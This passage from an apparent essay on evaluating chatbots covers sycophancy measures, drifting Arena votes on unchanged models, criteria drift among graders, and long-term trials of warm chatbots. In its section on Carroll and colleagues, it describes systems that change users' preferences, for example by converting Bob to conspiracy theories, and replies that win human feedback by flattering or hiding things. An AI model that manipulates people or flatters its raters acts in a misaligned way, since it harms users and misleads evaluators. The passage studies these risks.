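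People outside a conversation can also judge whether the chatbot was sycophantic. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) presents a questionnaire for this purpose. To develop it, the researchers had participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rate statements about the chatbot's behaviour. A tester could use the questionnaire to assess whether a reply is sycophantic, whereas an approval rating records only whether someone liked it.

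Standards for an assistant are hard to set because "assistant" covers many roles. A writing coach, a critic and a friend should respond differently to the same poem, and users don't always say which they want. Somebody also has to write the standards, and Gabriel argues that the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. A document written inside one company doesn't meet that test just because it is public.

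Even so, this seems the best basis for judging the content of advice. With it, testers know what to check before a launch, and users have something definite to dispute. Approval should still count, because a chatbot that people find disrespectful may drive them to a worse one. In Naveed and Fain's second study, 198 people revised emails with the chatbot's help, and the drafts improved on average with all four versions. The average gain was largest with the objective version, but the quality of the final drafts did not differ significantly between versions. For a task like that, a tester would have little reason to accept a large drop in satisfaction.

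### Is this paternalism?

Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. Telling the café owner that his plan needs 300 customers a day doesn't interfere with his choice. He can still open the café, and a good assistant would then help him write the menu. A chatbot that leaves out the figures to make its reply more enjoyable does more to steer his decision.

The charge is stronger against a tester who scores chatbots by how well they serve users' interests. A chatbot trained on that score might learn to discourage every risky plan, or to keep arguing after the user has decided. A standard for the role can guard against this by requiring the chatbot to state a serious risk clearly and then respect the user's decision. Testers can check both parts by having a simulated user acknowledge the risk and ask for help anyway.

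It is reasonable to encourage a user who has seen the figures and still wants encouragement, and OpenAI's plan to offer several personalities makes sense for such requests. The plan wouldn't have solved the problem in April, because users then hadn't asked to be flattered.

ChatGPT's scale makes the objection harder to dismiss. A client who dislikes an accountant's manner can find another accountant, but OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and its default settings reached most of them at once. That is a good reason to publish the standards and let outsiders test them. Falling back on approval would not solve the problem, because rewarding approval also shapes what all those people read, and they are even less likely to notice it.

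The charge also doesn't apply when the risk falls on someone else. A tester who marks a reply down for ignoring the risk to the savings of the café owner's wife is protecting her rather than him.

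## Votes on unchanged models: how standards of judgement shift

The users who complained about ChatGPT in April 2025 were right that it had changed. People make similar complaints about almost every popular chatbot, but some of those chatbots may be as good as before. Their users may expect more because they have since tried better ones. Approval falls in both cases, so a company that mistakes the cause may try to fix a model that hasn't got worse.

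In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Zihan Chen, Lei Nico Zheng and Di Zhu tried to separate the two explanations by looking at votes on unchanged models.

### Harsher verdicts on the same models

The researchers used Arena's public record of blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They left out 23 of the 129 models because a company could put a newer model behind the same name, as with the original Gemini Pro. The other 106 were dated versions, such as the GPT-4 of June 2023, or models whose files anyone could download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of unchanged models.

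They then compared each pair only with itself at different dates. If voters reject the same two models more often in 2024 than in 2023, the cause must be the voters, their prompts, or how the models or the website are run, because neither the versions nor the opponents have changed.

Voters rejected unchanged models more often over time. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Most pairs were compared for only a few months, so this trend comes from many short, overlapping records. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share increased in all fourteen, and overall it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

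When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger of the two models about two thirds of the time. That share showed no trend over the year's seven months of data, with a margin of error on the change of about two points either way, while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share of wins fell by several points in the first months, when there were few votes, so the evidence that comparisons held steady comes mainly from 2024.

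Meanwhile, the models on the site improved greatly. According to the ratings, a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet across all battles, "both are bad" made up 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. Judged by this rejection rate alone, chatbots would have appeared to make no progress.

### Why a comparison can hold while a verdict drifts

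Chen, Zheng and Zhu describe a vote with a simple model. The voter sees a quality in each reply, q₁ and q₂, and has a threshold, r, that a reply must reach to be acceptable:

"both are bad" if the larger of q₁ and q₂ is less than r

Otherwise the voter picks the reply with the higher quality. (This version leaves out ties.)

Suppose a voter thinks one reply to the café owner deserves 6 out of 10 and the other 4, and she considers anything below 5 bad. She votes for the first. A year later, she has used better chatbots and her threshold has risen to 7, so she votes "both are bad". She still thinks the first is better, because that judgement depends only on the two replies. "Both are bad" is an absolute judgement, so it also depends on her threshold.

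A higher threshold can still affect comparisons indirectly, by changing which battles produce a winner. Suppose the stronger model wins 60 of 100 decisive votes, and voters become pickier and reject both replies in 20 of those battles. If the stronger model had won 12 of the 20, it now wins 48 of the remaining 80, which is still 60%. If it had won 18, it now wins 42 of 80, or 52.5%. The threshold model allows either result, so the flat trend in Arena's 2024 votes might not hold elsewhere.

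The drift can also affect a leaderboard through the way it counts ties. The study's ratings count "both are bad" as half a win for each model. Suppose A wins two thirds of the decisive votes against B, and decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of all votes, which is about the size of the fall in 2024. Under this rule, A's lead shrinks from 83 points to 66, even though no voter has changed their mind about which model is better.

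### Prompts, settings and the website

The table repeats the main trend, then shows tests of other explanations for it. Each test uses only votes or changes that the explanation should not affect.

| Possible cause | Votes or changes used | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
|---|---|---|
| – | All pairs of fixed models | 1.71 |
| Harder prompts | Easy English prompts with a single message | 1.30 |
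| Companies running the models differently | Models whose replies kept a steady length | 1.16 |
| Changes to the website | Trend between one change to the voting page and the next | 1.03 |
| Different voters | The same voter identifier over at least a month | 1.90 |

The rise is smaller in several of these tests but doesn't disappear in any of them.

A change in the prompts is the hardest explanation to exclude, because the public record doesn't contain their text. It does contain difficulty labels, which a language model assigned afterwards using the same criteria for every date. Adjusting for language, code, mathematics and these labels hardly changed the trend, but people could still have asked harder questions in ways the labels miss. The researchers calculated that, under a standard assumption about hidden differences, prompts would have to explain about twelve times as much of the variation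 in votes as the recorded features do to account for the trend, which seems unlikely. The closest thing to a direct test used prompts that recurred many times. It gave a rise of 1.61 points a month, but the margin of error was nearly two points, so the result is inconclusive.

A fixed model can also give different replies if the company changes its settings or standing instructions. The researchers checked for this by looking at the length of replies. Only eight of the 40 models they could check passed a strict test of stability, so some of the models called "unchanged" may not have been. The rise among those eight is the most convincing evidence here, although a company could change replies without changing their length.

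### New voters or pickier ones

In Arena's votes, the researchers found a rise within individual voter identifiers, which a change in who was voting would not produce by itself. Such a change often lowers a product's ratings, because enthusiasts try it first and more critical people arrive later. In a much smaller set of votes, where the same identifier had judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month. Counting only first recorded votes, newcomers were also harsher by 1.25 points for each month later they arrived.

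The identifiers come from network addresses, however, and a whole university may share one. If enthusiasts there voted in 2023 and sceptical classmates joined them in 2024, the record would show one voter becoming harsher though nobody had changed. Conversely, someone who has voted from home for a year and then votes from a new office will appear as a newcomer with high standards. The comparison within identifiers also covers only those that came back, which were 6% of all identifiers and accounted for 29% of the votes. So the evidence that individuals became pickier is good, but weaker than the evidence that the votes became harsher.

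It is even harder to say why voters became harsher. The obvious explanation is that they got used to better models. The psychologist Harry Helson proposed decades ago that people judge things against a level set by their past experience. Voters were no harsher in the battle right after meeting a strong model, which fits a standard that moves slowly. But the average strength of Arena's models rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months could explain the change equally well. Voters may also have learned to spot errors they used to miss, and their votes would look the same as if they had raised their standards. The data end in August 2024, so they don't show whether voters kept getting harsher.

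### Re-anchoring on fixed models

An evaluator can correct for the drift without knowing its cause, provided that it affects all models alike. Chen, Zheng and Zhu tested this on 18 fixed models with plenty of votes:

1. Take one model and set aside every pair that includes it.
2. Use the remaining pairs of fixed models to estimate how much harsher votes were in each month.
3. Subtract that amount from the "both are bad" share on the model's own pairs.
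4. Check whether any trend is left.

Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting worse, by an average of 1.40 points a month across all 18. Afterwards the average was 0.19. Three models still had a clear upward trend and one had a downward trend.

Suppose rejections of a company's chatbot rise from 15% to 25% in five months. If rejections of the fixed reference models rose by eight points over the same period, only two of the ten points need an explanation specific to the company's chatbot.

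The method needs somebody to keep running old models and showing them to voters, who would probably rather see new ones. Old models also stop being useful once voters reject nearly everything they write. The researchers suggest a stricter version that keeps the prompts and replies fixed as well, which would remove the problem of harder prompts. Retraining a predictor on recent votes, as Arena does with AutoEval, keeps it in line with current tastes but doesn't show how much those tastes have changed.

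The raw share is sometimes more useful than the corrected figure. If people now need more from a chatbot than they did in 2023, a company that wants to know whether they are satisfied should look at the raw share. The researchers sensibly recommend publishing both. The correction matters most when somebody combines absolute verdicts from different dates, for example by training a chatbot on several years of thumbs-up ratings, because a reply that earned a thumbs-up in the first year might not earn one in the third.

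### The same choice three days later

People also give different answers when their standards haven't changed. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Only one reply used stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged the same replies again without seeing their earlier answers.

| First verdict | Same reply preferred again | Share |
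|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Both together | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Strong preferences should be more stable, and the researchers used only those to test their reward model. But with so few comparisons, chance could easily produce a 15-point gap. A repeat verdict of "about the same" also counted as not choosing the same side, so 58.6% isn't directly comparable with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

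Ignoring ties, agreement would be 68% if each person favoured one reply but chose it only 80% of the time. Such inconsistency, like a predictor's random mistakes, has little effect on the result of a large vote. But the drift on Arena went in one direction for over a year, so more votes wouldn't have removed it. When a few people change their verdicts, an evaluator needs to know whether the cause is random inconsistency or drift. A retest after a few days gives a baseline for judging a change over months.

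### Criteria that change during the grading

Standards can also shift within an hour. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's output. The participants assessed how well a model had picked out the names of people, companies and other things from 100 tweets. They marked outputs as good or bad, and the tool looked for checks that agreed with their marks.

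Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while judging outputs. They added new criteria when they saw kinds of mistake they hadn't anticipated, and they reinterpreted old ones. Two participants at first failed any output in which the model had picked out anything other than proper nouns. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. One of these two also mentioned twice that they had marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier marks, though they didn't believe it was bad.

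Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, and they conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before looking at outputs. Nine people and one task are weak evidence for such a general claim, but it is plausible. For example, a tester might require every reply to the café owner to state that he needs 300 customers a day. If she then reads a reply that says he needs a third of the village every day, she may see that this is just as good and replace her rule with a better one that accepts both.

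Suppose instead that she first requires a warning about his savings, but drops the requirement when she finds that hardly any reply contains one. She has then adjusted her standard to match what the chatbots write. The proper-noun rule may have changed for the same reason. The study doesn't show whether the participants had understood the task better or merely lowered their expectations. Standards on Arena rose as people saw more replies, but at least one standard in this study fell.

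A tester can allow for shifts in her standards by grading a trial batch, revising the criteria, and then grading everything again under the final version. She should also record why she changed each rule, so that others can judge whether the change made the standard clearer or just more convenient.

### When the chatbot changes the person

The chatbot itself can also change the standards people judge it by. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual mathematics, one fixed function scores whatever the system does. They let the function change over time, partly in response to the system's own actions.

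One of their examples is a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If the system shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. Bob as he is now scores each showing at −100, and Bob the conspiracy theorist scores it at +100. Suppose showing nothing scores 0 and the system has five chances to show him something.

| Whose scores count | Conspiracy theories all five times | None |
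|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −500 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | +300 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +500 | 0 |

If the system's objective is to please Bob at each moment, it should convert him, because the first showing loses 100 points and the other four gain 400. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks have roughly this objective.

Using Bob's final judgement makes things worse, because once converted he approves even of the first step, and his earlier objections are ignored. The researchers compare this to ordinary training on human feedback, in which annotators judge a reply after reading it. A reply can then win by flattering them or hiding something.

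Bob's initial preferences seem to give the right answer only because of where he started. If he had begun as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he ever changed his mind. The paper also describes a therapy chatbot that learns on the first day what its user, Charlie, approves of. If he starts out endorsing unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot will keep encouraging them after he might have begun to question them. In a third case, which the paper adapts from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A system that serves this ambition makes him a poet, and he turns out to hate the life.

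Bob's scores are not enough to judge his conversion illegitimate and leave him out of the calculation. The same scores could describe a pupil who dislikes algebra until a teacher makes her do some, and who then loves it, a change most people would approve of. The two cases differ in how the change came about, which the scores don't record.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims and find faults in all of them. The most cautious allows a system to influence someone only if every version of that person would prefer the result to having no system at all. This protects Bob, but it would also stop the algebra teacher, because the pupil's earlier self would object. The researchers don't conclude that the problem is hopeless, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how best to do it.

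These are invented cases with chosen numbers, so they can't show how often real chatbots change what people want. They are mainly useful to evaluators as a warning against relying on judgements from a single date. Someone testing an adviser chatbot could ask people beforehand what they hope to get from it, collect ratings along the way, and ask again at the end. Which answers count matters only if they disagree, and then the tester has to read the conversations to find out whether people had learned something or the chatbot had worn them down.

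### Liking and benefit over several weeks

Several recent trials have followed people for long enough to look for such changes. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report the most informative one in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions warm, personal and relationship-seeking, and others cool and formal.

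In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cool ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to four points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cool ones had risen. Helpfulness ratings for the warm and cool versions hardly differed at any stage. A one-day test would therefore have produced the same winner as a month-long one but greatly overstated its lead.

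Attachment, by contrast, increased over the month. People became sadder about ending the conversations, and this sadness grew faster with the warm versions. Those who had used a warm version were also more inclined to seek an AI companion in future, but their emotional health and social lives were no better at the end of the month than those of people who had used a cool version.

Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, which they describe as a sign of dependency. This figure needs careful interpretation because they sorted people into four groups by whether liking and wanting rose or fell, and about 25% would have landed in each group if both trends had been pure noise. The comparison between warm and cool versions of the chatbot is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a warm version rather than a cool one, about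 one more showed this pattern.

In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the sycophantic chatbot's appeal didn't fade. People felt more and more understood by it, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. But they felt no better understood by other people than the neutral group did. They were also less satisfied with their social lives, which the researchers' analysis links to how close the chatbot came to making them feel as understood as friends and family did. If that is right, the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends, much as better models may have raised the standard on Arena.

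People sometimes benefit from an app they like using. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week randomised trial of Flourish, an app built to improve well-being. Participants used it about three and a half days a week, although the study required only two. By the end, their positive feelings were about a third of a standard deviation higher than the control group's, and their loneliness had fallen faster. An app designed to improve well-being may help people more than a chatbot that is merely friendly, but the trials measured different things in different people.

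Longer periods are harder to study. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site for talking to invented characters, and contacted them again about a year later. It links continued companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. Only 439 people answered the second survey, though the study adjusted for the missing people statistically. People also chose for themselves whether to use the site, so users who were already withdrawing from their friends might have turned to it more.

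A randomised trial avoids that problem, but it needs the right comparison. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) acknowledges that its 28-day trial had no group without a chatbot and may have been too short to detect changes in well-being. Kirk's trial also mainly compared chatbots with each other, so it shows that warmth brought no extra benefit, not that using a chatbot brought none. A company choosing between two versions could randomly assign people to the old version, the new one or neither. It would ask the chatbot users each week how much they liked their version, and measure everyone's well-being before and after the trial. If the new version did better only in the first week's ratings, the company would have little reason to release it.
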